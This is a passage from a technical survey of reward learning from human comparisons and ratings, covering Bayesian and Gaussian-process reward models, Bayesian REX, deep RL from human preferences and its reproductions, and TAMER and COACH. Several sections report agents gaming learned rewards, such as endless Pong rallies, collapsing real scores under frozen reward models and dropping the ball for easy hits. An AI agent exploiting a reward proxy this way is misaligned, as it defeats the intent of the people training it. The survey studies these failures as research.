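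The simplest version scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of its features, R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is now a list of features and not the normal distribution. For a simulated car, these might be its speed, heading, distance from the centre of the lane and distance from another car. The posterior is a distribution over the weights w. If people never made mistakes, an answer that ξ₁ is better than ξ₂ would rule out every w for which w·(Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) is negative, which is half of the space. The logistic choice model allows for mistakes, so the answer only makes those weights less probable, and more so the further they lie from the boundary where the two trajectories score equally.

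Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used this approach for simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), then tried it with real people. Their distribution over w is log-concave, so it has a single peak and is easy to sample, and they chose queries to eliminate as much of it as possible. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses the same kind of update with a uniform prior. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) instead infers the prior from demonstrations, so the comparisons only have to refine it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) still uses the model. It limits the length of w to 1, which sets the scale that comparisons don't determine, and samples the posterior with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm proposes a small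 change to w, accepts it if the new weights are more probable and sometimes if they are less, and adjusts its step size as it goes.

Katz and colleagues worked out how many answers such a posterior needs in a practical case. They wanted to simulate realistic air taxi landings but had no flight records, because the vehicles weren't yet in service. Their reward has five parameters. They fixed two by hand, a large reward for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards, so that the expert wouldn't waste time judging flights that never land. The posterior covers the other three, which are penalties for jerk, acceleration and speed near the ground. These must be positive and add up to 1, so only two are independent.

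To make a query, the learner picks two weight vectors from its sample that are both probable and far apart, a variation on query by disagreement. It computes the best policy for each and shows the expert a set of landings from both. When a program answered in place of the expert, the estimated weights came close to the true ones after about 40 queries. Each query took less than 15 seconds to generate on one desktop processor, and Katz and colleagues estimate that 40 would take an expert about 15 minutes. They also made the program give some wrong answers at random. An error rate of 10 per cent had little effect. At 20 per cent the method learned more slowly but still came close after about 40 queries, and at 30 per cent it no longer approached the true weights. A human expert's mistakes would probably affect the estimates less at the same error rate, because people make most of their mistakes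 on pairs that are nearly equal.

Katz and colleagues used 40 labels for two unknowns, while Wilson and colleagues used only 25 for the twelve numbers of an acrobot policy. But Katz and colleagues had to find the right weights, and many different policies may produce the good behaviour that Wilson and colleagues wanted.

### Gaussian-process rewards

A weighted sum can't represent a preference for a moderate value of a feature. If a robot's golf shot has two features, speed and angle, no choice of weights makes a moderate speed or angle best. A designer can add features to get around this, such as the distance from the ball to each target, but then has to know in advance what people might care about.

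In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) let the reward be any reasonably smooth function of a few features. They model it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any labels are collected, the rewards of any group of trajectories follow a joint normal distribution. Rewards are strongly correlated when trajectories have similar features and almost independent when their features are very different. If someone likes a shot at 20 degrees, the model therefore predicts that they will like one at 21 degrees, but its prediction for 60 degrees barely changes. They also fix the reward at one reference point to zero, which removes the arbitrary additive constant.

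Earlier Gaussian-process methods also used comparisons. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that some of them modelled the outcome of a comparison as a function of both items at once, which doubles the number of inputs and gives no reward for a single trajectory.

Bıyık and colleagues use the probit choice model, under which the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process after even one answer. They use the Laplace approximation to replace it with a Gaussian process. The learner finds the most probable rewards for all the trajectories the judge has seen, then fits a normal distribution around this peak, narrow where the probability falls off steeply and wide where it falls off slowly. After N comparisons, the calculation uses a 2N × 2N table of correlations, which is only 30 × 30 for 15 comparisons. But the work in standard methods grows with the cube of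 the table's width, so doubling the number of comparisons takes about eight times as much computation.

In one study, ten people taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately scored the targets from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Everyone answered 50 queries in shuffled order, 15 for each of three methods and five random ones to test the predictions. The Gaussian process with selected queries predicted 74 per cent of the test answers, while a weighted sum with selected queries and a Gaussian process with random queries each predicted 62 per cent. The gap was statistically significant, but it amounts to only six of the 50 test answers. People's ratings of the robot's final shots are stronger evidence. On a nine-point scale, they were 6.9 for the Gaussian process with selected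 queries, 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random queries and 3.4 for the weighted sum.

The task suited the method because the game deliberately allowed a favourite target to lie in the middle. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, and the Gaussian process caught up but did not overtake it. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach becomes slow with many features. Someone still has to reduce each trajectory to a few numbers, although the reward can now combine them in any way.

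In the journal version of this work, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) add a variant for people who need only the best trajectory, not the reward of every other one. The variant got closest to the best trajectory when there were very few labels. The original algorithm was much slower to compute and did better, if at all, only after many queries. They argue that neural networks would avoid the need for good features but typically require tens of thousands of queries. The backflip took 900, so their estimate is too pessimistic as a general rule, but 900 is still sixty times the 15 queries each method used to learn a golfer's reward.

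### Bayesian REX: a network's last layer

In an Atari game, the agent sees only the pixels on the screen, and there is no obvious small set of features to start from. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which uses a neural network to find the features and then keeps a posterior over the weights that combine them.

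The network first learns to summarise each screen in 64 numbers. Most of this training needs no labels. The network has to use the summaries to predict which action the player took between two screens, what the next screen will look like, and how much time separates two screens from the same game, and to reconstruct the original picture. It also has to predict the preference labels. The researchers then freeze the network and compute the reward of a screen as a weighted sum of its 64 numbers.

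Sampling is very fast because the reward is a weighted sum. The learner can add up the 64 numbers over each trajectory once and store the totals. To test a new set of weights against the labels, it only has to multiply them by the stored totals, which takes 768 multiplications for 12 trajectories. Drawing 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop, not counting the training of the network. The older method of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train an agent for every reward function it considers, because it evaluates how well the demonstrator's actions would serve that reward. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

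The labels came from 12 recorded games of mediocre quality. A program labeled all 66 possible pairs by comparing their true scores. These labels contain less information than 66 independent answers would, because they only give the order of 12 games, which can be recorded in 29 bits. Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards still beat the best of the 12 games in all five titles tested. They averaged 391 in Breakout against 32 for the best recorded game, 5,505 against 1,332 in Beam Rider, and 735 against 600 in Seaquest, the weakest result. In three of the five titles, they also beat agents trained on a single best-fitting reward from an earlier method, T-REX.

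An agent that only maximises its expected return needs only the average reward from the posterior, because a policy's expected return over many possible reward functions equals its return under their average. Training on the average can still work much better than training on the single most probable reward. In Enduro, agents trained on the average scored 488, compared with 135 for those trained on the most probable reward. Getting more from the posterior requires using the spread of the samples, either to choose queries or to measure risk.

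Brown and colleagues used this distribution to measure risk. For a given policy, they calculated the return under each sampled reward function and looked at the fifth percentile, the level that the return exceeds under 95 per cent of the samples. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of 0 but an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy in the comparison. The policy that did nothing stayed alive for nearly 100,000 steps, and a small positive reward at each step would be enough to produce this average. The problem was clear from the fifth percentile, which was −1,557 for that policy and 31.5 for the trained one.

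The same check worked less well in Breakout. An agent that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 of a weak policy that did play. The best policy, which scored 401, had the lowest value, −370. None of the 12 recorded games had come near the upper rows of bricks, so the posterior gave some probability to hitting them being bad. A low percentile can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that it is unlike the ranked games. After the researchers added one game from the best policy and one from the idle agent to the ranking and sampled again, the percentiles were 289 for the best policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

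### Neural reward models with a small subspace

Freezing everything except the last layer assumes that the network has already learned the right features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead allows all the weights of a small reward network to change, but only in 200 directions. A full posterior needs the covariance of every pair of weights, which is millions of numbers even for a network with a few thousand weights. Restricting the posterior to 200 directions reduces this to 40,000.

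The learner finds the directions by training the network on eight warm-up labels and recording the weights as they change. It keeps the 200 directions along which they varied most. Random directions also work, and with enough of them they do as well or better. The posterior is a normal distribution over positions in this subspace, and an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates it after each label. The filter predicts the probability p that the person will prefer the first trajectory, then corrects the mean:

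new mean = old mean + gain × (answer − p)

where the answer is 1 or 0. The gain is large in directions in which the learner is still uncertain. The filter also shrinks the distribution in the directions that the answer has informed. It never has to return to earlier labels, which is where most of the speed comes from.

The filter calculates the gain by treating p as a straight-line function of the weights near the current mean. The slope of that line is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even prediction but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction therefore changes the weights little. This protects the model against careless answers, but it also makes the model slower to correct a confident mistake. The researchers found that the results were sensitive to all their noise settings. For example, the model overfits after a few queries if the prior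 is too wide and the assumed noise is too small.

They tested the method on 12 sets of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, a simulated hand and mazes. A program compared clips of 50 steps and gave the wrong answer about 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Each learner received the eight warm-up labels and 60 more. The alternatives tested included versions of the two approximations described above, with the Laplace approximation applied to a whole network and sampling applied to the last layer's weights. Runs with selected queries took 12.1 minutes on average with the Kalman filter, 354.6 with the Laplace approximation and 780.2 with last-layer sampling. An ensemble of five networks took about five times as long as the filter. Bayesian REX took only five minutes because it sampled once, using a fixed set of labels, whereas here the sampler had to run again after every answer.

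The filter predicted held-out answers better than the ensemble and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as last-layer sampling. Its main advantage is speed. Choosing queries by information gain helped it only slightly more than choosing them at random, and the difference was not statistically significant, although the other three methods all gained significantly. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, using only the recorded data, better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. All the methods produced policies with similar scores, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. For someone who only wants a working policy from 68 labels, these experiments give little reason other than computing time to prefer one posterior to another.

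In a separate test with labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted held-out answers well, and selected queries were no better than random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. Even a distribution with several peaks might not be enough, because all these methods assume that a single reward function produced every answer, so the posterior represents only uncertainty about that function. To represent two people who disagree, the choice model would need a separate reward function for each of them.

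## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the training loop and its results

Wilson and colleagues' 2012 method needs so much simulation that it would be hard to extend to a neural network that plays a video game from the screen. Christiano and colleagues still asked people to compare pairs of short clips but dropped the posterior. Their method trains two neural networks side by side, a policy that chooses actions and a reward model that predicts what a person would think of them.

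### Three processes running at once

Training consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every time step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
2. A program cuts clips from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the policy switches to the updated predictions.

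These processes run asynchronously. The simulator runs much faster than a person can answer, so the policy keeps learning from the current reward model while new answers come in.

The reward changes while the policy is learning to maximise it, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had already worked with changing rewards. For simulated robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. For Atari games they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. They kept the usual settings for both, except that they adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for varied actions. Without enough variety, an agent could settle on one way of moving and fail to explore when the reward changed.

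The first clips come from an untrained policy that moves roughly at random. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all the labels compared such clips. On Atari, the first 500 labels did, and the reward model made 200 passes over them before the policy started to learn. Without this pretraining, the policy might have learned bad behavior from meaningless rewards and never unlearned it.

After that, the labelling slows down. On the robot tasks, the rate after T frames is proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it falls to half its initial value at two million frames and a third at four million. The Atari formula uses 5,000,000 in place of 2,000,000. The early labels give the policy a usable reward, and the later ones cover behaviour that it discovers only as it improves. With real people the schedule was approximate, because the contractors worked at uneven rates.

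### Fitting the reward model

The reward model for the robots is a small network with two layers of 64 units that takes the robot's observation and action as input. The Atari model is a convolutional network, the usual type for images, and takes the last four screens as input. Clips last 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the robot) and about 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps). Training uses the logistic choice model and the cross-entropy loss, with the allowance for random answers.

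Even the small network has more than 4,000 weights, so it could memorise 700 answers without learning anything general. To detect this, the researchers held back a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37 per cent, and measured the loss on them. A penalty on large weights kept this loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The penalty increased when the ratio rose above that range and decreased when it fell below.

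The researchers trained an ensemble of three such networks, each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so a sample may repeat some labels and omit others. They rescaled each network's output separately and used the average as the reward. The final reward had a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. Without this rescaling, a refitted model could suddenly give ten times as much reward for the same behaviour, because comparisons don't fix the scale.

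The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show a person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, and each of the three networks predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip. The person sees the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair, the variance is about 0.11 and the program is likely to select it. If all three predict 0.5, they rate the clips about equally good, so the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, even though the person's answer is just as hard to predict. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

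### Removing other clues to the task

Christiano and colleagues removed the early endings that revealed part of the task to the agent in the robot tasks. They instead added a penalty to the true reward for leaving the permitted range, for example by falling over, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from the labels. Atari games still restarted when they were over, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended. The scripted judge applied a penalty at that point in every game except Pong.

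A network could also learn the reward by reading the score on the Atari screen, so the researchers blacked it out in all the games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They dropped the robots' usual penalty for large forces because a person watching a clip can't see force.

### What changed from the 2012 model

The 2017 method uses the labels to learn a reward instead of a target policy, and finds the policy by reinforcement learning. It replaces the posterior with three networks and their disagreement, which takes much less computation but gives little information about which other rewards would fit the labels.

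Christiano and colleagues took their clips from whatever the policy had been doing, so the two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, unlike in 2012. A common starting state would have been hard to arrange, because a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds can't reach most of the states that a program might draw at random. Different starting situations make the comparison harder to interpret, and the researchers told the Atari contractors not to worry about how an agent had got into its situation.

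The contractors' main instruction was to pick the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This steers people towards judging by summed reward, as the choice model assumes, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that such wording has only a modest effect. The instructions also described good behaviour for each task. For Hopper, the robot's centre should move to the right, and contractors should use height to choose between clips that are roughly tied. The benchmark runs with people therefore test whether contractors can apply a short written rule consistently enough to train an agent, not whether the method can discover a goal that nobody has put into words.

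### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to running on four legs. For each task, the researchers trained one agent with 700 human labels, others with 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels, and another on the true reward.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, but their progress was less stable. The human labels ranged from half as efficient as the scripted labels to equally efficient. The true rewards were fairly easy to learn because each was a simple formula based on distances, positions and speeds.

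With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This seems odd because the labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it rewarded movements that usually lead to success as well as success itself. A label applies to a whole clip, so the reward model may assign some of the reward to the steps just before the rewarded moment. The agent then gets useful feedback sooner. Differences in reward scale or the entropy bonus could also explain a gap this small.

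On the Ant task, a four-legged robot learned substantially more from people than from the script. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which guided the robot better than the small bonus for staying upright in the benchmark's reward. The gain came from a better description of the task, which a designer could also have written into the script.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and Hopper's progress was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule. The general result is convincing because it holds across eight tasks, but the difference between human and scripted labels on any one task could be partly due to chance.

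### Seven Atari games

Each Atari agent learned from 5,500 human labels. Each label compared two 25-step clips, so the clips total 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of the 50 million steps in a run.

The number of scripted labels is less clear. Christiano and colleagues write that they compared the human runs with runs using 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, the same numbers as for the robots, but then discuss results from 3,300. They also describe human labels as often comparable to "40% fewer" scripted ones, and 3,300 is 40 per cent fewer than 5,500. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists the 2017 scores as coming from 3,300 and 5,500 labels. The smaller numbers were almost certainly copied by mistake from the robot experiments.

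The follow-up replaced A2C with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action and acts on the estimates. This table gives the scores from scripted labels for the six games that both studies used:

| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
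| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the 2017 experiments, agents trained on scripted labels scored close to agents trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close too, but learned more slowly. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they never matched the agents trained on the true reward, but they improved a great deal and often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

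In several games, the learning algorithm mattered more than the number of labels. Doubling the labels didn't improve the DQN agent's average score in Pong and lowered it in BeamRider and Qbert, while switching from A2C to DQN raised the Enduro score from 0 to well over 1,000. The follow-up changed other things too, so the algorithm may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a poor score doesn't prove that an agent had too few labels, because the agent may have failed to learn from a good reward.

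In most games, agents trained on people's labels did about as well as those trained on the script's labels, or slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the weaker results came from labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on people's labels never learned to beat the first level. Short clips of this game can be confusing, so people may not have been able to tell which was better.

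In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on the true reward. An A2C agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has almost nothing to learn from in the game's score. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn before it managed to pass anyone. But the baseline was weak. Christiano and colleagues note that DQN achieves comparable results from the game's own score.

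### The backflip and two other new behaviours

The researchers then used the same settings to train three behaviours that had no reward function, and supplied the labels themselves. One was Hopper's backflip, which took 900 queries and less than an hour. With the usual schedule, about 225 of the queries would have shown an untrained Hopper, so the researchers must have begun by preferring movements that fell far short of a flip.

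Half-Cheetah, a flat robot with a front leg and a back leg, learned to move forward on one leg with 800 queries, also in under an hour. The third task, keeping level with the other cars in Enduro, took about 1,300 queries and four million frames. The agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars for much of each episode, but changes in the background confused it. Enduro's scenery changes with the weather and the time of day, and an unfamiliar background can easily change a reward model's output even when the agent is driving just as well.

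The people who gave feedback in these demonstrations knew how the system worked and could see what it was getting wrong, so they may have needed fewer labels than a contractor would. No runs were repeated.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one by one to find out which mattered. For each robot task they used 700 scripted labels and averaged five runs, and for each Atari game they used about 5,500 labels and averaged three runs.

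"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" tests choosing queries at random instead of by disagreement within the ensemble of reward models. Random queries worked better on some tasks, so choosing by disagreement hurt performance there. Another test used a single reward model, which also required random queries because there were no other models to compare it with. Since this test changed both the number of models and how queries were chosen, the fair comparison is with three models and random queries, not with the full method.

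Later work gives little reason to think the agent needs an ensemble during training. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model because choosing queries by disagreement had not improved on random selection and had slowed the updates. However, Zhou and Biyik found in 2026 that selected queries helped an ensemble of five predict held-out answers, so query selection can work in other settings.

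On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried replacing the clips with single time steps, and the results were much worse for the same number of labels. A longer clip gives more information per label but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge it. People needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true, so they used clips of one to two seconds.

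Another experiment replaced comparisons with exact scores. The reward model was trained on the total true reward of each clip, taken directly from the program, and learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a total contains more information than a choice between two clips. The scores contained no human error, so the problem was in fitting the reward model to them. Christiano and colleagues think this happened because the size of the rewards varied so much. Squared error gives most weight to the largest totals, while a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, where they had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

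### Endless rallies in Pong

One experiment collected all the labels at the beginning, from the untrained policy, and then left the reward model unchanged. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that getting the ball past the opponent is good. A reward model fitted to these clips can predict people's answers well by penalizing misses without rewarding scoring. An agent can then earn a high predicted reward by rallying endlessly, because it avoids the penalties. With online labels, people would soon compare clips of these rallies with clips in which the agent scored, and their answers would correct the reward model.

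Offline labels can fail even if they cover a whole successful training run. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run on each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had the finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its real score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model overrated. The original agents sometimes found such behaviour too, but it lasted only until clips of it were labelled. The researchers saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

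McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes a reward fail in this way. They trained Half-Cheetah on scripted labels and varied how much the agent practised between rounds of labelling, from one million steps in total to eight million, while keeping the number of labels the same. With more practice, the original agent did better, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse. With eight million steps, the agent ran well most of the time, so most of the clips showed good running. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of a new agent's clumsy first movements, and probably gave poor guidance on how to get past them.

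An ensemble did help with this problem in a much simpler task, a small grid in which the agent should stay in one of two rooms. The original agent learned equally well with one reward model or five. With a single model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, some getting almost no reward. With the average of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original. A neural network may predict a very high reward for a place that was rare in its training data, but five networks are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. The test is tiny, but it suggests that experiments that score only the original agent will underestimate how much an ensemble helps.

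A good score for the original agent is weak evidence that the method has learned the person's goal, because the reward model and the policy develop together. The reward model only has to be right about what this policy does at each stage of training. That may be enough for someone who wants one working agent, but anyone who hopes to reuse the reward for a different robot or a better algorithm should test it by training a new agent.

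### What later reproductions found

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding the method as a side project. The work took eight months instead of the expected three and cost about $850 in computing. His agents learned Pong from scripted labels, and he trained another, by answering the queries himself, to keep level with the traffic in Enduro. Training the Enduro agent took about two and a half hours, including an hour to give the first 500 labels. His version of the game had a time limit, so the weather never changed and the agent never saw the new backgrounds that had caused problems for the original agent.

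He managed this without several parts of the method. According to the notes to his code, he used one reward model, chose queries at random, kept the labelling rate constant and made no allowance for random answers. The only safeguard he needed against the model memorising the labels was dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. His results show that these simple tasks don't require the missing parts, although harder ones might. He also noticed that his Pong reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, though the game awards points only for getting it past the opponent. This fits the explanation that learned rewards are better shaped. For Enduro, he wondered whether the model had generalised at all, since his labels covered nearly every position a car could take on the road.

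His most useful finding may be about reliability. For a couple of months nothing worked, because he had forgotten to rescale the images that went into the reward model. The model's accuracy on the labels, the usual measure, looked fine throughout and so did not reveal the fault. Later he reran settings that had already worked on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and they succeeded in only one of three attempts. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2017 results with human feedback, which came from single runs.

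*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested an implementation of the method on small diagnostic tasks with scripted labels, and also found that results varied widely between runs. The paper's explanation is that the agent sometimes reaches an excellent state that the reward model has not been trained on. The predicted reward for that state is more or less arbitrary, and will often be lower than for a familiar, moderately good state. The policy then learns to avoid the excellent state, so no clips of it reach the judge and the error is never corrected. On one task, which requires ten correct choices in a row before any reward, the method did worse than algorithms that learn from demonstrations.

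They tried three remedies. The most reliable was to make the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time while it produced clips for comparison. Slowing the policy's learning helped a little on the ten-choice task. A bonus for behaviour that had rarely appeared in the queries also helped on that task, but did badly on two tasks with many possible states, probably because the agent explored too much.

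A similar problem may have affected *DIY RLHF*, a teaching version by the software company AE Studio. It runs the three processes in turn, so that one person can take a break without the policy overtraining on an outdated reward. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart after two rounds of labelling and training, which took less than half an hour. The Atari agents got stuck. The Pong agent hit balls in the lower half of the screen but lost every point in the upper half, and the Donkey Kong agent stopped on the way to the first ladder. The developers thought more training would have helped but did not try it.

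Other projects have kept the core of the method and changed other parts. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the same choice formula and loss but doesn't assume the researcher knows how often the judge makes mistakes. For *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*, Rapidata trained a simulated spacecraft with a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It collected 500 human labels at the start and 200 more after every 500,000 steps, for a total of 4,300 over ten million steps.

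Most of these tests used scripted labels, and it is uncertain how well their results carry over to people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared scripted labels with labels from a crowd on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. They found that scripted labels are a good substitute for human ones in some circumstances, and that the two can produce similarly good policies without agreeing closely.

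Ibarz and colleagues got less encouraging results from human labels on Atari, using a version of the method that also learned from recorded human play. Contractors' labels beat the script's only in BeamRider. They did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also tried to help the agent by favouring behaviour that seemed promising, which had worked well in Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball, so the agent sometimes let it drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

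## Ratings: learning from scores instead of comparisons

Ratings can show that two clips are both terrible, which a comparison can't, and each label requires watching one clip instead of two. But Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that their simulated robots learned better from comparisons than from exact scores. Methods that learn from ratings differ in how much behaviour each rating covers, from a single action to a whole trajectory, and in what they assume the rating means.

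### Feedback on single actions

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback h to action a in state s. Each key press adjusts the model to reduce the squared error (h − Ĥ(s, a))², and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Moments without a key press don't change the model, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

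The agent does not try to maximise its total feedback over time. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the feedback is a judgement of the action rather than a reward to accumulate. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) say in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that treating feedback as reward often leads agents into cycles that keep earning approval. If a trainer praises a dog for each step towards a door, the dog may earn more praise by approaching the door repeatedly than by going through it.

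People also take time to react. In the mountain car problem, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action at a time. Knox and Stone assume that a key press refers to an action from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

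Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the comparison algorithms, which learned from the game's score, cleared five or fewer. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. The best comparison algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

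TAMER's model was a weighted sum of hand-made features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network so that people could train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen. The loss for one piece of feedback and one recent action is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the person meant that action. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, two to four seconds after the throw, so the researchers allowed for delays of up to four seconds. They also trained most of the network in advance, without labels, to compress the screen into 100 numbers. During training, the agent went back over old feedback every ten time steps.

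Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Bowling, giving about 1,000 pieces of feedback per session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same screens, and their agents learned nothing useful. Bowling suits this kind of feedback because the agent has only four actions and the result of a throw is clear within seconds.

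### Feedback that depends on the current policy

Both versions of TAMER assume that the same action in the same state always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing green squares. The researchers programmed the dog to take a bad, mediocre or good route on its first two attempts and a mediocre route on its third. On a scale from −50 to 50, the workers gave the first step of the third attempt an average of +9.8 if the earlier routes had been bad, −18.3 if mediocre and −10.8 if good. The workers seem to have judged whether the dog was improving.

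The researchers built a method called COACH on this result. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage over the current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. A^π compares an action with what the agent usually does, whereas the optimal advantage A* in the regret model compares it with the best available action. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. An agent that always takes the worst action should get +1 for trying the middle one, but an agent that always takes the best should get −1 for it.

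COACH has no reward model. Feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size. Approval makes the action more likely and disapproval makes it less likely. If the feedback really equals the advantage, this is a standard policy gradient update, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test with TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught the robot to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but one more reward for staying made it drive forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the model lowered its estimate for staying, whereas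 under COACH any approval strengthens the behaviour.

COACH's labels are harder to reuse. Feedback given on the agent's policy ten minutes ago may be wrong for its current policy, and a person would have to watch a new agent from the start.

### Scores for whole trajectories

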